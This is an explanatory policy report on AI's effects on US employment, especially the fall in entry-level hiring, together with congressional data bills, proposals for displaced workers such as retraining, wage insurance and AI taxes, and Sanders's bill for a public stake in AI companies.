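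The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, with little sign of more young workers leaving or losing their jobs. It appeared where people use AI mostly to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mostly to help with their work. Experienced workers in exposed occupations had no comparable gap, perhaps because AI is better at textbook knowledge than at what people learn on the job.

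The gap on the same measure was 15% in July 2025. Lawmakers may also have seen a 13% figure from the study's first version, but it is not comparable with the 19% because it came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remained when they excluded technology firms and allowed for higher interest rates and remote work, but it shrank when they accounted for the education each occupation requires. Some of the differences between exposed and less exposed jobs also began before ChatGPT. Their sample has too few small firms and shows a larger gap than national surveys do. It also leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period, so it could miss jobs at start-ups.

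A second study, *Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), rated each college subject by the AI exposure of the occupations its graduates usually enter. The Census Bureau working paper found that among new graduates in the most exposed subjects, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying industries.

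This design can follow graduates who end up in another field, whom a study of one occupation would miss, but it cannot show whether a particular employer used AI. Computer science graduates were also looking for work while the technology industry was cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, compared their prospects with those of people who graduate into a major recession, but this kind of evidence is too weak to support the word "created" in the headline.

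The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on low- and middle-income workers, concluded in *Class of 2026* that AI exposure did not appear to be causing the weak job market for young graduates. It noted that the share of recent graduates in jobs that do not need a degree had risen slightly in three years but was still lower than in 2017.

Employers themselves report more hiring. Strada's *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era* surveyed nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters in spring 2026. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% reported an increase in entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% reported a decrease, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). The chamber presented this as an effect of AI, but the percentages include changes in hiring for any reason. They also count employers, not jobs, so one large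 company that stops hiring could outweigh dozens of small ones that each hire one more person.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They compared current white-collar employment with what it would have been if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. There were about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million projected from the trend, according to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*.

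White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap of 1.5 million is larger than that fall because it measures the shortfall from a rising trend line, not the number of people who lost their jobs. It would be different if the researchers had based the trend on other years. Irwin and Brown reported that the researchers attribute the gap to employers not hiring workers, rather than laying them off.

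They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20% of postings, that drop would reduce their share to between 18.4% and 19.4%. The change is modest but fits the payroll evidence.

The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the 1.5 million. The institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, had already identified a decline in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. Axios reported in February that this decline began long before recent AI advances threatened wider job losses, which supports the researchers' caution.

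AI may also affect pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), by two researchers at the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. It reported a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found changes in employment but not in base pay.

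Some of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Averages for a whole occupation can hide a fall among its youngest workers. The Apollo result is strongest among service workers and the lowest paid, which is odd if office software is the cause. Pay at the bottom had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, and a return to normal could produce a similar result.

### Two bills to collect better data

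An earlier bill to track automation's effect on jobs lapsed in January 2025. Senators have since proposed two more, both bipartisan. Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* in November 2025. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act in December, with support from Democrats John Hickenlooper and Maggie Hassan and Republicans Jon Husted and Roger Marshall (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts*, 2026).

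| | Warner–Hawley bill | Banks–Hickenlooper bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Publicly traded companies, federal agencies, and private companies that the Labor Department selects | Employers that carry out a mass layoff |
| What they must report | Layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining that are substantially due to AI | Whether AI was a factor in the layoff |
| How often | Every quarter, within 30 days of its end | When there is a mass layoff |
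| What the Labor Department would do | Publish the data and send Congress a summary within 60 days of each quarter's end; analyse the net effect twice a year | Hire AI experts, set up a research hub and track how workers move between affected jobs |
| Changes to federal surveys | Optional: companies could report through an existing Labor Department or Census Bureau survey | New questions on how workplaces use AI and which occupations it affects most |

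The Warner–Hawley bill would produce figures quickly, but they would rest on each company's opinion of its own motives. The bill does not define "substantially due", and managers often have several reasons for leaving a post empty. A company that wants to impress investors might attribute job cuts to AI when weak sales caused them, while one worried about its reputation might blame weak sales for cuts caused by AI. The bill sets no penalty for failing to report. Companies would have to report the industry affected but not workers' ages or occupations, although the labor secretary could add those.

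Banks chairs the HELP subcommittee on employment, which discussed his bill at a hearing on 29 July 2026. He complained that existing statistics too often fail to show how AI is changing tasks and which jobs will grow or shrink. Most of the experts who testified played down the risk of mass unemployment and expected AI to change tasks and skills more than it would eliminate jobs. Ken Clark, who heads a workforce investment group in Indianapolis, said the greatest long-term risk was the loss of the career paths through which workers gain experience.

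Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, proposed linking what firms say about AI in government surveys to data on their hiring and wages. Researchers could then compare firms that use AI with similar firms that do not, though firms that adopt AI may differ in other ways. She also wanted employers to add each worker's occupation to the wage records they already file. Those records would then show which occupations were losing jobs, and companies would not have to explain the losses.

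Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. The Warner–Hawley bill went to the HELP Committee, where Sanders would normally become chair once Democrats control the Senate. If its sponsors reintroduce it, he could schedule a markup for it.

### A company that stops hiring juniors

A hypothetical publicly traded company has 1,000 office staff, including 120 juniors in their early twenties. Ten juniors leave for other employers every quarter, and the company has always hired ten graduates to replace them. In January it starts using AI to do the departing juniors' work and stops replacing them. It also cancels a plan to create 20 more junior posts. By December it has 960 office staff, including 80 juniors, and has hired 60 fewer graduates than it would have without laying anyone off.

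The monthly Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) is one official source that would record this. It counts vacancies, hires, resignations and layoffs (Gould 2026, *Economic Indicators JOLTS analysis*). The table assumes that each survey or sample includes the company.

| Measure | What it would register | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff announcements | Nothing | The whole change |
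| Mass-layoff disclosures under the Banks–Hickenlooper bill | Nothing | The whole change |
| JOLTS | 40 fewer hires than the year before, and no rise in layoffs | The reason, and the age of the people affected |
| Unemployment rate | Graduates who look for work and find none | Graduates who take a worse job or stay in education |
| ADP payroll study | A fall from 120 to 80 young workers | The reason, and the cancelled expansion |
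| Job advertisements | Fewer entry-level postings | The reason |
| Warner–Hawley reports | The 40 posts left empty, if the company attributes them to AI | The 20 posts it never created |

The last row depends on a clause in the Warner–Hawley bill that counts an unfilled post only if someone occupied it during "the prior quarter". Nobody ever held the 20 cancelled posts, so the company would not have to report them. The clause might also count some posts twice. If a junior worker left in February, the post was occupied in both the last quarter of the old year and the first quarter of the new one, so it could appear in two consecutive reports. The sponsors could fix both problems by asking companies how many entry-level workers they hired in each quarter and in the same quarter a year earlier.

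The clause would miss the most at growing companies, and Anthropic may be one of them. DoNews' *AI正在打断职场的"晋升天梯"* (2026), a Chinese-language column on workforce data that Anthropic published in October, reports that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires in a year, even as it expanded rapidly. Their share of its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. A company growing fast enough could report those percentages while keeping every existing junior post filled.

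The unemployment rate is a poor guide to this kind of change. Gould found that the national job market held steady in September 2026 but new entrants were still struggling. Members of Congress who wait for unemployment or layoffs to jump could miss several years of graduates who never got a first office job.

### How the parties describe the problem

Democrats more often present job loss as a question of who holds economic power. Sanders's staff called it a "war against workers", blamed decisions by corporate executives, and accused the Trump administration of helping those executives. Foushee called for retraining and pointed to unemployment among Black Americans, which her office put at 7.5% in 2025, compared with 3.8% for white Americans. Warner is more moderate and wants data that will help AI create opportunities "instead of leaving workers behind".

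Republicans are more divided. Banks talks about helping workers master the skills they need "in the AI economy", which assumes there will be enough jobs for people with those skills. The Trump administration promotes AI as essential to American competitiveness, as Axios noted in *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025). Hawley sounds closer to Sanders when he says AI "is already replacing American workers" and that he wants it to work "for the people, not the other way around".

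Lawmakers who disagree about remedies still share an interest in better data, partly because collecting it doesn't commit them to a remedy. Banks can support a survey to find out which skills to teach, and Warner and Hawley can support company reports to find out who is replacing workers. They are likely to disagree again once they have the data. If hiring of junior workers keeps falling while total employment grows, Banks could argue for training and Sanders for giving workers more control over how companies use AI.

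Congress could usefully help graduates who cannot find a first job before it knows whether AI or high interest rates are the cause. But a tax on AI companies to pay for the damage is harder to justify without knowing how much of it they caused. The data bills matter most for decisions like this tax, because company reports alone would not provide enough evidence.

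## What have lawmakers and companies proposed for workers displaced by AI?

Some proposals would slow the loss of jobs, some would help people move to new work, and others would replace lost income. Republican sponsors have mostly backed better data, training and tax credits. Democrats have gone further and proposed taxes on AI companies to pay for larger benefits and public jobs. Congress had passed none of these measures by early December 2026.

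GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* lists six bills on AI and work from the year to March 2026. Nearly all focused on data or training, and most of the expensive plans came later.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Status | Main help for workers | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce of the Future Act | Sens. Lisa Blunt Rochester, Mazie Hirono and Adam Schiff, all Democrats | Introduced in 2025 | Grants for teaching and training | Taxpayers |
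| Training tax credit | Reps. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican | Proposed | Retraining by current employers | Taxpayers |
| Schatz's plan | Sen. Brian Schatz, a Democrat | Announced in February 2026 | Retraining with a living stipend and health benefits | AI companies |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Reps. Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, all Democrats | Introduced on 7 August 2026 | Public jobs | AI companies |
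| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Sen. Mark Kelly, a Democrat, with no cosponsors at first | Introduced on 24 September 2026 | Higher unemployment benefits and paid placements | Large technology companies |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Sen. Ron Wyden, with Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren, all Democrats | Draft text released on 23 October 2026 | Longer benefits and income during retraining | Partly data centre operators, through a separate bill |

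The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) calls Wyden's bill draft legislation, although several news reports said he had introduced it. Mark Warner and Josh Hawley's joint bill only requires employers to report AI's effect on jobs.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

OpenAI released a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, in April 2026. It covers taxes, benefits and working hours, but Altman described it as a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). On its web page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to people who want to develop them.

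Anthropic was more specific. In the economic framework it published in June, Anthropic (2026) tied its proposals to the unemployment rate:

- **About 5%.** Wage insurance, training grants and tax incentives for companies that keep their staff.
- **About 10%.** Longer unemployment benefits, and monthly payments to people who have used them up.
- **Above historical peaks.** Long-term income support, probably with new taxes to fund it.

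Unemployment was 4.3% at the time, according to an Associated Press report carried by WBOC.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the framework, Amodei wrote that policy could not give people a sense of purpose, but it could buy time by slowing job losses and supporting those affected. He thought governments should "readily accept the costs and market inefficiencies" of doing so, because growth from AI would probably offset them.

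Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* committed $200 million to a fund for trials and evaluations of promising policies. Another $150 million would pay for a national fellowship for people early in their careers. The fund could help show which programmes work, but it would not pay benefits to displaced workers.

### Slowing the loss of jobs

Anthropic proposed multi-year tax credits for companies that adopt AI and move staff into substantially different roles. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also wanted incentives for firms to "retain, retrain, and invest in workers". However, a company can claim a credit for workers it would have kept anyway. Anthropic acknowledged that such schemes can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud, as a pandemic relief programme did.

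If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic would also support regulating how fast companies displace workers. It argued that the rules would have to cover every company because "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market". Its framework does not specify whether the rules would cap layoffs, impose a waiting period or do something else.

Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper have proposed a milder measure. Federal law already requires most large employers to give 60 days' warning of a mass layoff, and their bill would make those employers also disclose whether AI was a factor. A similar state requirement had revealed little early on. Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* quotes a state labour official saying no employer had yet cited AI on its layoff forms. But over nine months, the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 17,000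 job losses nationwide that employers had publicly blamed on AI or automation. Andy Challenger, a senior vice-president at the firm, thought employers' reluctance to blame AI might be fading.

Few federal proposals would limit automation in a particular job. One that comes close is the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Sens. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, and Jim Justice, a West Virginia Republican, introduced in July 2025. It would give callers the right to ask for a human agent based in the United States. The Communications Workers of America union supports it. The bill would protect jobs only as long as enough customers preferred to talk to a person.

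### Does retraining work?

Training is the remedy with the most support in both parties, but the proposed sums are small. The Workforce of the Future Act would authorise, for fiscal 2026, up to $160 million for teacher development and recruitment and up to $90 million for workers most affected by AI, according to Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025). Divided among a million displaced workers, the $90 million would come to at most $90 each.

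Gottheimer and Lawler would instead give employers a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). An employer would have to spend about $8,300 a year on a worker's training to get the full amount. The credit would help people whose employers want to keep them, but not anyone already laid off.

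The closest American precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which paid for training and extra months of income support for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition. Evaluations of it conflict. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica found that participants were still earning less than similar unemployed workers four years after losing their jobs, partly because training had kept them out of work.

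The economist Benjamin Hyman later found a more favourable result. He compared workers whose applications went, more or less by chance, to lenient government investigators with those whose applications went to strict ones. Over ten years, workers who got the help earned about $50,000 more in total. His method is more convincing because people who choose to enter a training programme may already have worse prospects than those who don't. But the annual gain had disappeared by the tenth year. If AI keeps changing which skills employers want, the benefit of a single course might fade even faster.

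Anthropic noted that the evidence on traditional government retraining is mixed, while shorter courses tied to particular employers and industries have produced significant gains. In randomised trials, the best of these courses raised earnings by more than 10%. But they mainly served low-wage workers and screened applicants first, so it is unclear whether they would help a laid-off accountant as much.

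### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays displaced workers who take a lower-paid job part of the difference for a limited time. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) included a version for workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid less than $50,000 a year. It covered half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $48,000 to $36,000 would have received $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second, because of the limit.

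Anthropic reads the American evidence as showing that wage insurance gets people back to work sooner and pays for itself through higher income tax receipts and lower unemployment payments. It also reports that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Congress would therefore be taking a risk by assuming that a national scheme would pay for itself, especially one covering the younger and better-paid workers whom the American programme excluded.

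Amodei's essay describes a more generous version that would pay the whole difference between the old salary and the new one. Workers would then have little financial reason to hold out for a better job while the payments lasted. Anthropic's framework instead recommends a cap.

### Longer and larger unemployment benefits

Kelly's bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of previous wages for 26 weeks, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).

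Wyden's draft bill would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and extend the benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The usual limit is now 26 weeks. The bill would also create "Transition Wages" for people who retrain after losing work to technological change. Accounts differ on how long those payments could last, from 26 extra weeks to two years.

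Critics of generous benefits worry that they discourage people from looking for work. Anthropic cites research on the 2008–09 recession and the pandemic which found that longer benefits did little to discourage job seeking and helped families keep up essential spending. Those slumps were temporary, though. In a permanent contraction, longer benefits would still protect families, but workers might have no jobs to return to when the benefits ran out.

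Timing is a harder problem, because Wyden's 52 weeks of benefits wouldn't apply until national unemployment reached 8.5%. At the current rate of 4.3%, roughly 7 million more people would have to be out of work first. The drop in hiring of young workers could continue for years without pushing the rate anywhere near that level. OpenAI's idea would expand benefits when job losses due to AI passed a set level, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. That would avoid the delay in principle, but it would require a reliable count of those losses, which the government doesn't have.

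Graduates who have never had a job generally cannot claim unemployment insurance. Wyden's draft includes a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the regular system, which might reach some of these graduates. Anthropic's proposal would pay new entrants who had searched for work without success, but only if unemployment reached recession levels. Kelly's bill addresses the problem most directly, with grants for paid placements that lead to careers relying on human judgement and relationships.

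### Taxing AI companies

Casar, Foushee and Jacobs want to tax large AI companies at rates that would increase when unemployment rose above 5%. The tax would start at 2% of the value of the tokens a company sells or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is greater. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes. The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to cities, nonprofits, unions and others to create jobs in areas such as housebuilding and child care, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Representative Greg Casar's office.

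Kelly would tax digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms. The money would go into an AI Horizon Fund, which would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and pay it back over time. His office did not give Roll Call an estimate of the taxes' annual revenue. At Casar's starting rate of 3%, a tax would need to cover $1 trillion in revenue to raise $30 billion.

Other Democrats have proposed different taxes. Wyden's separate draft would put an excise tax on data centre operators and remove some of their tax breaks. Warren has called for a tax based partly on the energy data centres use. Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reported that Schatz planned a progressive tax on AI revenue. Bernie Sanders's 2025 staff report proposed a "robot tax" on companies that automate heavily.

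Supporters of a tax on AI argue that the tax system already favours machines. An employer pays payroll tax on wages but not on software, and it can often deduct the cost of new equipment quickly. Osmonbekov noted that Bill Gates has made the same case for taxing tokens and robots. A tax on AI would reduce machines' tax advantage and raise money.

The tax would also fall on uses of AI that destroy no jobs. A hospital that used a model to help nurses with their records would probably pay more for it, just as a company that replaced its clerks would. For open-weight models, Casar's bill tries to separate these uses by taxing the company that deploys the model only if it does so to cut workforce costs. Tax officials would then have to establish why a company employed fewer people, which economists have struggled to do even with millions of payroll records.

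Amodei has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models, the same as the starting revenue rate in Casar's bill. He called it a "reasonable solution", though not in his own economic interest. OpenAI recommended higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings in an April paper, according to The Decoder. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI told Osmonbekov whether it supported the taxes proposed in Congress.

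Anthropic's framework lists taxes on tokens, computing power and capital gains as possibilities, but only if unemployment exceeds historical peaks, and it says the company is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that scenario. Unemployment reached about 25% in the Great Depression. If Congress waited for a comparable figure, it would have to write a new tax during a crisis, and the companies would have kept the money that an earlier tax would have collected.

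### What unions want

Senator Mark Kelly's bill has substantial union support. Sean O'Brien, general president of the Teamsters, praised it for "putting working people at the table", according to *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Kelly's office. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, welcomed a tax on large technology companies, with the money going directly to workers and communities. Local branches of the Teamsters and of the United Food and Commercial Workers also backed it.

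These statements show that the unions want a say in how employers introduce AI, as well as money for people who lose out. Kelly's office collected them to promote the bill, so they don't show what the unions would change. A council that includes labour experts would oversee Kelly's fund. Anthropic said workers and unions should help shape its proposals, and promised to consult them after it had published the framework.

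### A basic income and a shorter week

Amodei thinks a large share of workers would need long-term income support if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. He named a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as one option and suggested funding it by taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains.

A basic income of $1,000 a month for every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. A 3% tax on AI companies' revenue could raise that much only if their sales were more than three times the size of the current US economy. Funding it would require much higher tax rates or the extraordinary growth that Amodei expects.

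The nonprofit OpenResearch tested cash payments in a trial that Altman helped fund, giving 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years. On average, they worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group, so most did not stop working. But the trial took place when jobs were available, so it could not test what happens when employers need far fewer workers.

Sanders wants to share out the remaining work through a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. ESG Dive listed this among the proposals in his staff's report. He introduced a bill in March 2024 to phase in the shorter week over four years, but it lapsed. OpenAI suggested piloting a four-day week at full pay.

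In a 2022 British trial, 61 companies tried a four-day week for six months, and 56 decided to continue. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because the companies had volunteered and there was no comparison group. Cutting hours from 40 to 32 at the same weekly pay raises the cost of an hour's work by 25%. Companies whose staff could not produce 25% more per hour would have a stronger incentive to automate.

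### Acting before the losses appear

*AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reports that more than 200 economists and AI figures called in July 2026 for action on AI's social and economic disruption. The same month, Anthropic economist Peter McCrory said he had so far seen no significant effect from AI on the US labour market (Fortune, 2026).

The think tank Equitable Growth argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to help workers now.

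The case for waiting is strongest for permanent and expensive measures. If AI creates enough new work, as earlier technologies did, a tax on its use would slow a change that leaves most people better off. Amodei argued in May 2026 that when AI does 90% of a job, people can expand the remaining 10% and become far more productive. But in June he again warned that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property" of the technology. Even if new jobs appear, they may be in other places or require skills that displaced workers lack.

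Many states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that took months to deliver emergency benefits during the pandemic. Anthropic recommends replacing them now, which would also help in an ordinary recession. Congress could also pass benefit extensions that take effect only if unemployment rises, which would cost little if forecasts of AI job losses proved wrong.

Another proposal is a commission to study the problem first. Jay Obernolte and Sara Jacobs introduced the House version of the bill, which would give the commission 13 months to recommend policies on retraining, unemployment insurance and tax, according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI. Google, Microsoft, Meta and IBM endorsed the bill. A commission is easier for companies to support than a tax, and its recommendations would take effect only if Congress acted on them.

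Blake thought Wyden's plan was unlikely to get through the Republican-controlled Finance Committee. Its chances improved after the November election, which put Wyden in line to chair the committee in January 2027. Democrats could also try to pass taxes and benefits through budget reconciliation, but they would still need President Trump's signature. Trump has not endorsed any of these taxes. He said in June that he would talk to AI executives about "giving back something to the public", and predicted that the public would "become very rich".

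## How could the public get a share of AI companies and a say over them?

The public could have a share of AI companies' profits, a vote on their decisions, or both. Politicians often discuss the two together, but either can exist without the other. Alaska's oil fund pays residents a yearly dividend without giving them a vote on where companies drill. A town that can reject a data centre has some say over AI but may earn nothing from it.

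Sen. Bernie Sanders would take half the stock of every large AI company to give the public both a share of the companies and a say over them. Sam Altman and President Trump have also spoken in favour of public stakes, but neither has proposed giving the public that much control.

### Sanders's plan to take half the stock

AI companies trained their models on the books, songs, code and conversations of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment. Sanders argued in a *New York Times* article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, that the public should therefore share in the wealth. On 18 June 2026 he introduced S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), in the Senate. It would create a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to public purposes or directly to citizens. The bill had no cosponsors, according to *‘Make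 AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026).

Sanders calls the measure a one-time 50% tax, but companies would pay it in stock. Under the U.S. Senate bill, each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of all shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but together they would own half the company instead of all of it.

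The company would have to do this for every class of stock, which matters because some founders hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta but owns a much smaller portion of its stock. With half of each class, the public would have half the votes as well as half the value.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, advanced robotics or large AI models. A model would count as large if its developer trained it with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's frontier law. The bill would therefore cover chipmakers such as Nvidia as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. It would also cover companies that lose money, because the test uses sales, not profits. A company that handed over too little stock would have to raise the Treasury's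 holding to 60%, which would give the government outright control.

Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, so that the public would own half of the AI business alone. Google would have to separate Gemini from its search engine, although it uses AI in both. The new AI company could not be owned by a company in another industry or share directors with one. Ninety days is very little time for this, given that AT&T took about two years to carry out its court-approved break-up in the 1980s.

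### The commission that would vote the shares

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury Department, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the members, with Senate confirmation, from lists that congressional leaders submit.

| Seat | Who submits the list |
|---|---|
| Chair | Senate majority leader |
| Vice-chair | Speaker of the House |
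| Labour representative | Senate majority leader |
| Expert in managing large public funds | Speaker of the House |
| Expert in AI development, deployment or governance | Senate majority leader |
| Expert in privacy | Speaker of the House |
| Representative of public safety or national security | Senate majority leader |

Members would serve five-year terms, and no more than four could belong to the same party. They could not own stock in the companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years afterwards.

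The commission's goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but not profit. The commission would also choose people to sit on each company's board, who would pursue the same goals even at the expense of other shareholders. For example, they could vote against replacing 5,000 support staff with AI even if it would make the company more money.

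With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a shareholder majority. It would also probably win most votes, because many shareholders in large public companies never vote, though it could not win if every other shareholder voted against it. Shareholders rarely vote on day-to-day decisions such as when to release a model, so the commission would depend on its directors for those.

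Sanders has said that he wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but one clause could seriously weaken the commission on safety. It would bar the commission from using its votes in competing companies in a way that had the effect of coordinating "the competitive conduct of such companies". This is a sensible guard against price-fixing. But if the commission wanted OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all to delay a dangerous kind of model, a company could argue that the clause forbids a joint delay.

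### What the dividend would be worth

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimated that a 5% annual dividend from the fund could pay more than $1,000 to everyone in America. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or roughly $1,020 for each of about 342 million people, before the fund's running costs.

| Case | Value of the public's stock | 5% of that value | Per person |
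|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | About $1,020 |
| Valuations halve | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | About $510 |
| The same companies give 5% of their stock instead of 50% | $700 billion | $35 billion | About $100 |

The bill uses an average of month-end values, so a crash would not cut the payment all at once. If valuations halved in the middle of a year, that year's payment would be about $770. Alaskans have seen such swings in their own dividend, which fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 the next year.

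The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, but people would receive payments only if Congress passed a further law. Congress could also spend the money on health care, education or housing.

A bigger problem is that the fund would have to make the payments without selling its stock. Sanders told reporters the money would come from the companies' dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. Since private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to collect $350 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

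Many AI companies have no profits to distribute. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, twice its revenue, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter. When reporters asked Sanders what would happen if the companies stayed unprofitable, he said, "We will see what happens." He added that the public could not lose money on stock it had not paid for. That is true, but the public might not receive the $1,000 if the companies make no profit.

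The bill's two aims can also conflict. If the commission stopped a company from cutting jobs or releasing a risky product, the company might earn less and pay a smaller dividend. Sanders would accept that because he puts control first, but his office promotes the dividend without mentioning that tighter control could shrink it.

### Altman's meeting with Sanders

Altman and Sanders met in the senator's office in the first week of June 2026, just after Sanders announced his plan. Altman had asked for the meeting, which lasted nearly an hour. People familiar with the conversation told Cappelletti and Kim that Altman said he, too, wanted the public to have equity in AI companies. He said he could not support a 50% stake but offered to work with Sanders to promote the general idea.

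Sanders wanted half the stock so that the public would have the power to make decisions. He also objected to the industry's election spending. After he and Sam Altman spoke, Sanders's spokesperson, Jeremy Slevin, said, "Unfortunately, Sam Altman did not commit to any of those." Altman called the conversation "great" but acknowledged that they "obviously don't agree on everything". Two weeks later Sanders called it a "good discussion" and Altman a "good politician", and said the companies' interests and the public's were fundamentally at odds.

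These accounts differ more in tone than in substance. Altman agreed that the public should share the wealth but refused a stake that would have let the public overrule him. He may have come partly to shape an idea he already liked, since he had privately suggested a government stake to Trump administration officials well before Sanders announced his bill.

### Smaller stakes and other offers

In its April paper on industrial policy, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". By July, Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to US sovereign funds, according to a *Financial Times* report described by Moon (2026).

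OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in June, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). A gift of a 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion, but at Sanders's payout rate it would pay each American only about $6 a year. Even if every company in Sanders's estimate also gave 5%, the payment would be about $100 a year.

A 5% shareholder has little control. It can ask questions and sometimes rally other investors, but on its own it cannot block an ordinary vote or, in most companies, elect a director. If founders hold shares with extra votes, 5% of the stock may carry less than 5% of the votes.

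The government could get more control through a "golden share," which gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, however little stock the holder owns. In 2025 the Trump administration took one in U.S. Steel that lets the president veto steps such as moving the company's headquarters. A golden share in OpenAI would let the government block specified decisions without owning half of the company. Half of OpenAI in non-voting stock would bring in far more money than 5% but give the government no control. Congress can choose separately how much money and how much control to seek, although Sanders and Altman argued over a single percentage.

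Trump said on 5 June that a public stake could become "a partnership with the American public". He also said that his voters and Sanders's were not far apart on economics. By the Cato Institute's count, his administration already held stakes in roughly 20 companies, including 10% of Intel. He had ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but no fund existed 16 months later, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026).

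Trump's advisers also differed over what to do with any AI stock. Semafor reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the stock for Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. The administration had not disclosed how large a stake it wanted or whether it would vote the shares.

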